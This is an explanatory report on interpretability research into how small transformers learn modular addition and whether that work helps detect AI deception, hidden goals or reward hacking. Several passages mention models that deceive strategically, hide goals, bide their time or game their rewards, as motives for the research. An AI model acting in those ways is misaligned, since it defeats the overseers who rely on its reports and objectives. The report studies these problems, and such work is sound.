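# What research on arithmetic in neural networks has delivered for AI safety

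## Why researchers study arithmetic inside neural networks, and what counts as a result for safety

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's weights (the numbers inside it) and internal activity to work out what computation it performs. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the computation themselves. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples, so a network can work very well without the people who trained it knowing how. Since 2022, much of the most detailed research on this problem has dealt with arithmetic. It began with small networks that do only modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock face) and went on to how large language models add.

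Researchers seldom studied addition in neural networks for its own sake. Many of them work on AI safety, and they hoped that a full account of a simple skill would lead to methods for finding deception, hidden goals or sudden new abilities in large models. Enough time has passed to ask which methods, claims and tools people later used on behavior that matters for safety, and which succeeded only because the researchers already knew how to add.

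### From prompt to answer

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts in full, but a very small network is enough to show how they fit together.

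In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and reverse-engineered it. Given the prompt "47 92 =", the network should answer 26, because 47 + 92 = 139 and 139 − 113 = 26.

The prompt has three tokens. The network looks up each one in the embedding, a table that holds a vector (here, a list of 128 numbers) for every possible token. It then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Every later part of the network adds something to these vectors, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

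Attention comes next, and it is the only stage that moves information between positions. This network has four attention heads. At the "=" position, each head assigns a weight to every position in the prompt, with the weights summing to one, and adds a transformed weighted average of the vectors at those positions to the stream. Nanda and colleagues found that the heads assign only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the weight to "=" itself on average, so nearly all the information they add comes from 47 and 92.

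The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, then works on the vector at "=" alone. Each of its 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's 128 numbers and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Without this replacement, the layer could only compute weighted sums. The layer then uses another set of weights to turn the 512 results back into 128 numbers, which it adds to the stream.

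Last, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. After successful training, the logit for 26 is the highest. Nobody designed the method that the heads and neurons use to get from 47 and 92 to 26.

Since every component contributes by addition, the logits split into shares. Writing U for the unembedding:

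logits = U(embedding) + U(attention output) + U(MLP output)

A researcher can therefore measure how much each component directly raised or lowered the score of a given answer. This measure is limited because the MLP's contribution depends on the output of the attention heads.

A large language model has the same kinds of parts but many more of them, with many layers in sequence, and arithmetic is only one of its many skills. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also put numbers in an awkward form. GPT-3's tokenizer splits a long string of digits into uneven pieces such as 28, 79, 23 and 598, so the digits are not consistently grouped by place value when they reach the first layer. This example comes from Nanda's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the first write-up of the modular-addition project.

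### The standard tools

Researchers usually try to find a circuit, the set of parts and connections that carries out one behavior. The crudest method is ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a part to see what changes. Nanda and colleagues ablated the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP, once by setting it to zero and once by fixing it at its average. Accuracy stayed the same, so they left the path out of their explanation, although the loss, a finer measure of error, rose three- to fourfold from a tiny starting value.

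Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. For example, researchers can run a network that adds modulo 113 on "47 92 =", where the answer is 26, and on "47 30 =", where it is 77. They then repeat the first run, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the second. If the answer moves from 26 toward 77, that head carries information about the second number.

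A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read information from a model's activity. It can succeed even when the model never uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

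Steering is a more direct test of influence. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activity to change its behavior. They often compute it as the model's average activity on one set of prompts minus its average on a contrasting set.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to represent a model's activity as a few active components from a large dictionary, without being told which components to find. Researchers hope that each component will match one recognizable concept, because single neurons often seemed not to. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Nanda (2024) mentioned a neuron that responded to poetry, card games and poker. Researchers can also use the components to steer a model. When Anthropic turned up the component for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and a user asked about Claude's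 physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

These tools are still in use. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists probes, steering and sparse autoencoders among the field's actionable methods, along with newer methods that use an auxiliary model to describe a network's activity in words.

### Why addition is easy to check and deception is not

Modular addition has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible prompts, so Nanda and colleagues could plot a neuron's activity on every one. No one can do that for a language model, where a pattern that holds on a thousand prompts may fail on the next. The network is also tiny, with fewer than a quarter of a million weights given the dimensions above.

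Each arithmetic prompt also has exactly one right answer, which anyone can compute. Researchers can list in advance the ways a network might find it. The network might store a table of answers, add the numbers and subtract 113 when the total is 113 or more, or treat the numbers as angles and rotate by one and then the other, which is close to what Nanda and colleagues found. Researchers can derive different predictions from these methods and test them. A stored table is no help on pairs that were missing from training, and Nanda and colleagues trained on only 30 percent of the pairs so that they could test on the rest.

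Arithmetic has a known algorithm, so researchers can write down a correct procedure in advance and check an explanation against it. This gives a wrong explanation many chances to fail. Researchers still have to find out which procedure a particular network has learned, and Nanda describes the one in the modular-addition network as unexpected.

Researchers can easily generate thousands of labelled examples for a probe that detects the second number in a sum. A probe for deception needs examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack them. Suppose a model gives a user a false figure. It may have made a mistake, repeated an error from its training text, or played a role set up by the prompt. Or its internal activity may have contained the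 true figure while it gave the false one in order to mislead. Only the last case is strategic deception, and to tell it from the others, researchers need the kind of information about the model's internal state that the detector was supposed to provide. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

A hidden goal is no easier to study, because researchers have not agreed on how a network would store and pursue one. They therefore have no candidate algorithm to write down and look for.

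It is also uncertain whether deception would show up as cleanly as addition does. The modular-addition network performs a single task, whereas a language model also uses many rough heuristics. An audience member at Nanda's talk asked why deceptive behavior or goal seeking should be implemented by clean circuits rather than by those heuristics. Nanda's intuition was that the more important something is to a model, the more dedicated circuitry it will get. "But no one's tested this," he added. In 2024, the case for going from arithmetic to deception therefore rested on a guess about how large models are organized, which even a complete understanding of the modular-addition network could not have confirmed.

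### The argument from small models to safety

Research on arithmetic was supposed to help safety in steps. First, someone reverse-engineers one trained network completely, which shows that networks are not hopelessly opaque. Other researchers then improve the methods from that work until they can handle large models. Safety researchers can then use those methods to look for bad reasoning behind good behavior, or to notice a dangerous ability while it is still forming. Nanda follows this reasoning in his talk. He cites modular addition as evidence that mechanistic understanding is "at least possible" and then asks how anyone could tell an aligned system from one that is biding its time.

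Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments of this kind, two of which recur throughout the arithmetic literature. One is auditing for deception. Nanda thought this "a much lower bar than fully auditing a model", perhaps possible for someone who could identify circuits only in scattered parts of the model. If so, this safety goal doesn't require complete reverse engineering, and fully explaining a small network that does addition is a less obvious first step than it seems.

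Researchers also study arithmetic to learn how to forecast new abilities in models. Nanda and colleagues open their paper with this motivation, citing a finding by Pan and colleagues that increasing a model's parameter count by as little as 30 percent led to reward hacking, where the model scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective. Such abrupt changes come with little warning. Nanda and colleagues proposed that understanding the mechanism behind an ability could let researchers measure its growth before performance changes.

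They wrote that it was unclear whether full understanding would ever scale to large models. They found it relatively plausible that partial knowledge of large models, guided by small ones, would be enough to build useful measures. Failing that, they hoped to use small networks to develop measures that require no human understanding. Their own analysis took a great deal of manual work and produced measures for small networks on one task. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise warn that findings from toy models and hand-picked simple tasks may not carry over to settings that matter for safety.

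The first project did not follow a plan. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says the true reason for it was that he was on holiday and "extremely nerd-sniped", and he calls the safety rationale post-hoc reasoning. This does not refute the safety argument, but it does mean that nobody chose modular addition because it resembled deception, so any resemblance needs separate evidence. Each step of the argument can also fail on its own. A fully explained adder supports the first step and hardly bears on the rest, so the later history matters more than the elegance of the original result. Two leading laboratories have since moved away from complete reverse engineering.

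### Three grades of transfer

The claim that arithmetic research "helped safety" can mean many things, so this report defines its terms. "Transfer" means applying a method, claim or tool from arithmetic research to safety-relevant behavior in a language model.

Direct transfer means that somebody used the result or tool itself on such behavior. An example would be using a measure built for modular addition to predict when a language model will start to hack its rewards. Using a new measure inspired by the old one would not count as direct transfer.

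Indirect transfer means that the arithmetic work shaped a method, a standard of evidence, or the people who later did safety research. Nanda claims roughly this in a later review of the modular-addition project. The review says the project's main impact was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible at all, and that it also had a large impact by drawing people into the field. Nanda finds the algorithm itself and the explanation of how the network learned it "much less interesting", and thinks others overrate them. An author's opinion of their own influence is weak evidence, and Nanda concedes that the effect on recruitment is hard to measure. Still, Nanda does not claim direct transfer, despite having every reason to claim more.

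The third grade is that no use has been found in the public record as of December 2026. A later application could change this grade. A result with this grade can still be correct, or even important to the theory of how networks learn.

An arithmetic result does not earn either of the higher grades just by predating a safety result. Millière and Buckner cite work with probes from 2018, well before the modular-addition project, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques draw heavily on earlier studies of circuits in language models. Arithmetic research has therefore borrowed tools as well as supplied them. A deception study that relies on a probe builds on the modular-addition work only if it took something specific from that work.

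## A small transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues studied modular addition because of a puzzle that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards had found by accident at OpenAI. The pair wanted to know how many example sums a network must see before it can add any two numbers. Their networks memorized the examples and failed on new sums. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), they then left some experiments running for days rather than hours, and came back to find that the networks could add. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) gives a slightly different account, in which a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training.

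### Learning long after memorizing

Power, Burda and colleagues published the first account, *Grokking*, in January 2022. They took the name from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined the word for understanding something so deeply that one merges with it.

Power and colleagues trained small transformers on incomplete tables of operations on two inputs. Some tables held addition, subtraction, division or a polynomial modulo 97, and others held ways of combining permutations of five objects. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or ordering to show that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations in which it appeared. They compare the task to solving a Sudoku.

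Their main example was division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. The network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy.

Engineers did not expect this. Once a network has memorized its training examples, it has almost no training error left to correct, and further training risks overfitting, which makes the network worse on new examples. Engineers therefore tend to stop at that point. They had sometimes seen small gains from training longer, but not a climb from chance to perfect accuracy. Hattie Zhou, a researcher not involved in the work, asked in MIT Technology Review, "Can we ever be confident that models have stopped learning?"

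Power and colleagues did not work out what method the networks had found, but they reported two clues. The first was that weight decay, a routine technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. The second was that when they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a ring.

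Grokking does not happen under all conditions. On the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, OpenAI's networks memorized their training examples but never generalized, even with 95 percent of the table. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly unusual setup. Nanda and colleagues found that their own network generalized at once if they trained it on 60 percent or more of the pairs, and not at all within the training run if they used 10 or 20 percent. Without weight decay or some other pressure toward simple solutions, it memorized the training pairs but did not generalize. OpenAI's showcase run, however, grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that certain instabilities in such runs have a similar effect.

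The main experiment used a simplified version of OpenAI's design, with one layer instead of two and no layer normalization, a rescaling step that complicates the mathematics. The network trained on 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,830 sums, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), with the weight decay parameter set to 1. It had memorized these sums by about epoch 1,400 but generalized only after around 10,000 epochs, when accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

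### Adding by rotation

The network that emerged places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. To describe the circle, choose a whole number k and define an angle, in radians, so that 2π is a full turn:

w_k = 2πk / 113

The number a then sits at the angle w_k × a, at the point with coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go once around the circle in order. With k = 14, each step of one covers 14/113 of a turn, or about 45 degrees, so the numbers go around 14 times and fill the same 113 positions in a different order. Researchers call k the frequency. For any k, 113 steps make a whole number of turns, so adding 113 to a number leaves it at the same point. The network therefore needs no separate step for the "modulo 113" part of the task.

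For example, 100 + 30 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 lies 44/113 of the way around the circle and 30 lies 81/113 of the way. Adding the two rotations gives 125/113, a full turn plus 12/113, which is the position of 17.

The network has only coordinates, so it has to perform the rotation with arithmetic on sines and cosines. It can easily get the coordinates of 100 and 30, because the embedding has a separate entry for every number and so can store any function of the number.

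Combining them takes two identities from school trigonometry. With x for the angle w_k a and y for the angle w_k b, so that x + y is w_k(a + b), they read:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

At frequency 14, the cosine and sine are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and −0.207 and −0.978 for 30. The first identity gives (−0.768 × −0.207) − (0.640 × −0.978), or about 0.79, which is the cosine for 17. The second gives about 0.62, the sine for 17.

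These identities require multiplication, and a network can't multiply two of its inputs by taking weighted sums. This network can form products in two places. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by the vectors it moves, and both depend on a and b. In the MLP, the neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Because ReLU is nonlinear, it also yields product terms. The effect is easier to see with squaring, another nonlinear function, since squaring cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) produces the term 2 cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) along with others.

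The last step compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

Each logit belongs to one fixed c, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants. The network can store them as weights and needs only a weighted sum to compute the logit. For c = 17, the angle on the left is a whole number of turns, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value. Because 113 is prime, no other candidate reaches 1 at any of the frequencies from 1 to 112.

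### Why one frequency is not enough

However, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Eight steps at frequency 14 cover 112/113 of a turn, so numbers that differ by 8 are adjacent on that circle. The neighbors of 17 are 9 and 25, and both score 0.998. The network could widen the gap by multiplying all its logits by a large factor, but that would take large weights, which weight decay pushes down.

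The network solves this by running the same calculation at several frequencies and adding the results. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around a circle, so a number has different neighbors on each circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores for 100 + 30 if all five count equally.

| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 9 and 25 | 1 and 33 |
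|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5.00 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 35, the answers 9 and 25 land almost opposite 17, which wipes out their score from frequency 14. The strongest wrong answers are now 1 and 33, and they trail by 2.41 where the gap used to be about 0.002. In physics this is constructive interference: waves of different lengths all peak at one point and partly cancel elsewhere. In the trained network the frequencies do not count equally, and 42 and 52 have the largest weights. The full formula for each logit is

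logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and α_k is the weight of each. Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found similar waves in an even smaller network, which they describe in Google's interactive article *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* The network had 24 neurons and no attention, and it learned addition modulo 67 with the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. They likewise explain that the network uses several frequencies to lower the loss without larger weights.

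### The evidence that the network works this way

Nobody had written this procedure into the network, and a researcher who expects to find trigonometry in a quarter of a million numbers may see it even if the network doesn't use it. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their account in four ways.

Nanda and colleagues began by looking for waves. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies. An arbitrary list would need all 56, but the embedding had appreciable strength at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. The attention weights and the neurons' activity also varied in waves with the inputs, and a short formula with one frequency per head accounted for 98 to 99 percent of the variation in each head's attention. The logits depend on both inputs, so a transform over both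 has 12,769 components. Only 20 were significant, and these were four products of sines and cosines for each of the five frequencies. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It shows that the network works with waves but doesn't show how it uses them.

For a more specific test using the weights, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the network's last two matrices to get a single map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. They could rebuild this map from ten patterns, a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55 percent of the map's size. The map therefore has a rank of about 10, so the logits depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the neurons. If the algorithm is right, those sums must be cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) for the five frequencies. Across all pairs of inputs, the predicted term explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the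 variance in each sum. The identity for the cosine also requires two products with equal and opposite coefficients, and at frequency 14 the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6.

They then examined individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the neuron's variance. These neurons fall into groups by frequency, and each group affects the logits almost entirely through waves of its own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 contribute almost nothing except a sine and a cosine of that frequency. The network therefore runs five largely separate calculations, one for each frequency, and adds the results.

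The evidence so far is correlational, so the fourth test, ablation, matters most. It measures the loss on unseen pairs, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent. They also removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, which raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing. Keeping only those ten directions halved the trained network's original loss.

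Replacing parts of the network with formulas worked too. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values their formulas predicted, the loss rose by only 3 percent. They also fitted the five weights in the five-term sum above and replaced the logits with that sum. It reproduced 95 percent of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer. This replacement lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

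The approximation outperforms the original, which suggests that the part left out was mostly noise. But the drop in loss is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems, because the formula is itself a correct way to add. It would also pick the right answers if it replaced the logits of a network that used another method. The 95 percent figure and the ablations are stronger evidence. Removing five frequencies out of 56 would barely affect a network that had stored a table of answers.

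Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other networks. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, all used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. So did networks with two layers, networks that added modulo 53 or 109, and networks trained on more of the pairs. The formula sometimes fit less closely, explaining 84 to 92 percent of the variance in the logits of two-layer networks and only 64 percent for one network that had trained on 80 percent of the pairs and used just two frequencies. Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network that had trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the algorithm, although other researchers soon found different algorithms in networks with a slightly different design.

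### What the account left out

Nanda and colleagues write in their abstract that they "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm, which is true of its steps but less true of how the network carries them out. The largest gap was the MLP. They showed that it takes in sines and cosines of a and b and outputs sines and cosines of a + b, but not how its 512 neurons, which only set negative values to zero, produce that output. Attention does only part of the multiplication, since just two of the four heads form products, at frequencies 35 and 52. The attention weights of the other two heads cancel out, so together these heads only amplify the incoming waves. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network compensates by using two heads for amplification.

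Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, called the MLP the final black box in these networks and opened it in a close relative, a transformer with fixed attention that adds modulo 59. They gave each neuron a phase, meaning the point in the cycle at which its wave peaks, and found that a neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. Pearce and colleagues had seen the same doubling in a tiny network a year earlier. It makes sense if one imagines infinitely many neurons with their phases φ spread evenly around the circle. Their summed contribution to the logit for c is then an integral with a known value:

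∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once around the circle, and Yip and colleagues write k for the angle that appears above as w_k. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. Yip and colleagues checked that the pattern held in 150 other transformers. Their explanation came almost two years after the paper by Nanda and colleagues and concerns a network that performs the intermediate steps somewhat differently.

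*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) has since proved that wave-shaped weights are sufficient for addition in a network without attention. The waves have random phases, with the output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that such a network gives the right answer tends to 1. The proof does not show whether training finds these weights.

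Another open question was why a network settles on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 rather than another set. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice, in two-layer networks, to something like a lottery. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its input and output phases line up.

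The original network's embedding also contains a sixth frequency that later parts hardly use, and 79 of its neurons do not fit the single-frequency description. Ablations show that neither affects the answer much. They would matter more in an audit for hidden behavior, where the auditor has to be sure that the network contains nothing beyond what has been explained.

### One recovered algorithm and the conditions behind it

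The January 2023 result gave AI safety a single worked case of researchers recovering a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network's weights. Nanda said the algorithm "fits on one slide." It matters that the algorithm was unexpected, because a method that can only confirm what researchers already suspect would be of little use for finding hidden reasoning. Few people would think of using trigonometry to add two whole numbers, although Nanda told Quanta Magazine that the approach makes sense for something built out of linear algebra.

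The surprise was limited, because Nanda and colleagues already knew what the network computed and only had to find out how, and the method turned out to use familiar mathematics. The network was also far simpler than a language model, and they acknowledged that similar work on language models had so far recovered only fragments of behavior. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else that networks now do.

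Besides the small number of possible prompts and the certainty about right answers, several conditions made the analysis possible:

- The researchers had a clue about where to look. OpenAI's plots had already shown the numbers in a ring, and Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, had noticed the periodic patterns inside the network early in the project.
- A suitable mathematical language already existed. The weights look like noise when listed number by number and become simple after a Fourier transform. Researchers have no comparable transform that would make deception simple.
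- Training had cleared away most of what did not belong to the algorithm. Weight decay favors solutions with few frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues used dropout instead, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, the networks still learned to add, but their embeddings were no longer concentrated on a few frequencies.
- One algorithm did all the work. Once the network had finished training, no second skill shared its neurons, so the researchers could delete everything outside the five frequencies without breaking anything else.
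- They could choose the design and train it again. They removed components that would have complicated the analysis, gave every number its own token, and compared runs from different starting weights. An auditor who receives a finished language model can do none of this.
- The network was small enough to take apart by hand. Nanda and colleagues wrote that larger models would probably require automated methods, and in 2023 they had none to offer.

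## Predicting sudden changes in what a model can do

Nanda and colleagues proposed that smooth changes inside a network could give warning of a dangerous ability before it appears. They could test this on the modular-addition network, which had suddenly improved on new sums. Because they knew which algorithm the network ended up with, they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network.

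The term "progress measure" comes from theoretical work by Barak and colleagues. It means a quantity that changes more smoothly than performance, changes before performance does and is causally linked to it. Ordinary loss does not meet this definition. It falls smoothly as language models grow, even where their scores on particular tests jump, but it does not explain why the jumps happen.

Reward hacking, the example that motivated the work, only partly matches what the work studied. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking by comparing models of different sizes, whereas Nanda and colleagues followed a single network through training. A measure that predicts sudden changes well within one training run may not predict them in the next, larger model.

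### Finding the algorithm in a half-trained network

Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations of the finished network's five frequencies into two measures, which they computed at many points in training.

The restricted loss is the loss measured after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the 20 components that belong to the five frequencies. A low restricted loss means that these components are enough to add correctly.

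The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training sums after only the five frequencies are deleted. Deleting them barely raises the loss if the network has memorized its answers but raises it sharply if the network adds by rotation. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network now relies on rotation even for sums it had once memorized.

The two measures divide training into three phases.

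| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls | rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | falls sharply |

During circuit formation, the network keeps giving the same answers to the training sums but computes more and more of them by rotation. The loss on both training and unseen pairs stays flat for 8,000 epochs, so anyone who watched only those two curves would think that training had stalled. Accuracy jumps only during cleanup, after the network has learned the algorithm, when weight decay removes the memorized answers that had been interfering on unseen pairs.

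This is good evidence for the first half of the safety claim, that an ability can take shape inside a network long before any behavioral test reveals it. The result also counts against Beren Millidge's proposal that a network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalizes. A random walk would not produce thousands of epochs of steady progress toward one algorithm. However, the restricted loss curve is not perfectly smooth, and it bends just as the jump begins.

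### Why the memorized answers lose out

The measures show the network switching from one method to another but leave open why it does so when its training answers are already correct. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from what training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its prediction loss by making its logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. But this usually requires larger weights, which increase the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits both fit the training data, training lowers the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

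Memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store every new example. The rotation algorithm already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. At a critical training set size the two are equally efficient, and above that size the network ends up using the rotation algorithm. For grokking to occur, the network must also learn the rotation algorithm more slowly than it memorizes, since otherwise it would generalize from the start.

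Varma and colleagues first checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers. The general table was right on all inputs, the other only on the training data, and training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. Grokking appeared when the general table needed smaller weights than the other but was slower to learn. If it needed larger weights, the test loss never fell. If both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell at once.

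They then studied one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers, where there is no rule to find. To measure the general algorithm alone, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95 percent of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric components. As predicted, when the training set grew, memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits, but generalizing networks did not.

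The theory also predicted two behaviors that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to add forgets how if training continues on too few examples. They trained networks on all the pairs until they were perfect, then continued on a subset. When the subset was smaller than a certain threshold, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. The old algorithm still fit the smaller training set, but memorizing the examples now required smaller weights.

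In "semi-grokking", the two circuits are so evenly matched that neither takes over. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 training runs, each using 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, and found at least six clear cases. One network ended with 83 percent accuracy on unseen pairs. The theory had allowed for semi-grokking but did not strictly require it.

These results are successful predictions from a theory of the mechanism. The theory predicts how a network will end up given the size of its training set, but not the epoch at which the network will change. Varma and colleagues list as open puzzles why general circuits develop more slowly and why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks.

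They also acknowledge a larger gap in their explanation, which relies on weight decay even though some networks grok without it. They suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, itself has a similar effect.

Other researchers have proposed different causes of grokking. Thilak and colleagues pointed to "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss during training, but many of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without any. Liu and colleagues showed that very large starting weights can cause grokking, because the network memorizes quickly and then takes a long time to shrink its weights. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory but doubt that it explains the delay in arithmetic. Other theorists describe a shift from a "lazy" regime, in which a network barely changes its internal features, to a "rich" regime, in which it learns new features.

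The theory depends on a condition that large models may not meet. Varma and colleagues think the switch is sharp in modular arithmetic because there are only two groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. They expect the many circuits of a language model to vary widely in both speed and efficiency. If so, some abilities may arrive gradually, and a theory of abrupt change in small networks would not apply to them.

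### How the waves form

The competition between circuits does not explain how sines and cosines first form in a network that starts with random weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives the most detailed account of this, for two-layer networks without attention.

The paper's equations show how one frequency wins the lottery within each neuron. For one neuron and one frequency, let φ be the phase of the input wave, ψ the phase of the output wave, and

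D = 2φ − ψ

In a trained network, D is zero for the frequency the neuron has settled on, which is the phase doubling described earlier. Early in training, the cosine of D controls how fast the wave grows, and the sine of D controls how fast its phases turn toward alignment. A wave that starts nearly aligned therefore grows quickly, while a badly aligned one must turn before it can do the same. Growth also speeds up as a wave gets larger, so a wave with a small head start ends up much larger than the others.

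The starting weights determine which frequency will dominate each neuron, so the outcome can be predicted from the network's internals before training. The proof assumes small starting weights and a squaring activation instead of ReLU. The supporting experiment trained on all the pairs, so there were no unseen sums on which the network could grok. The prediction also covers only the form of the solution, not when the network begins to generalize.

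A separate experiment did produce grokking, in a network trained on three quarters of the pairs for addition modulo 23. The network first memorized the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. Its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before it learned those too. It then generalized in two stages. In the first, weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies in each neuron while the dominant one kept growing, and the test loss dropped sharply. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay became the main force and slowly raised test accuracy toward 100 percent.

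In the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, the total size of the weights was already falling while the circuit formed, well before the jump, whereas in the modulo 23 network the weights were still growing as the test loss dropped. Someone who had learned from the transformer to treat shrinking weights as an early sign of generalization would have missed generalization in the modulo 23 network, even though both networks were learning the same kind of task with the same kind of waves.

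### What anyone could have known in advance

A more basic problem with restricted and excluded loss is that, although both change clearly before the jump, nobody could have computed them at that point. Computing either one requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Frequencies from an earlier run would not help, because networks with different starting weights end up with different frequencies.

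Another of their measures, the Gini coefficient, avoids this problem. Economists use it to measure income inequality, and here it measures how much a few frequencies dominate the weights. To use it, a researcher needs to know that frequencies matter, but not which ones. However, the coefficient rises sharply only during cleanup, when the jump is already under way.

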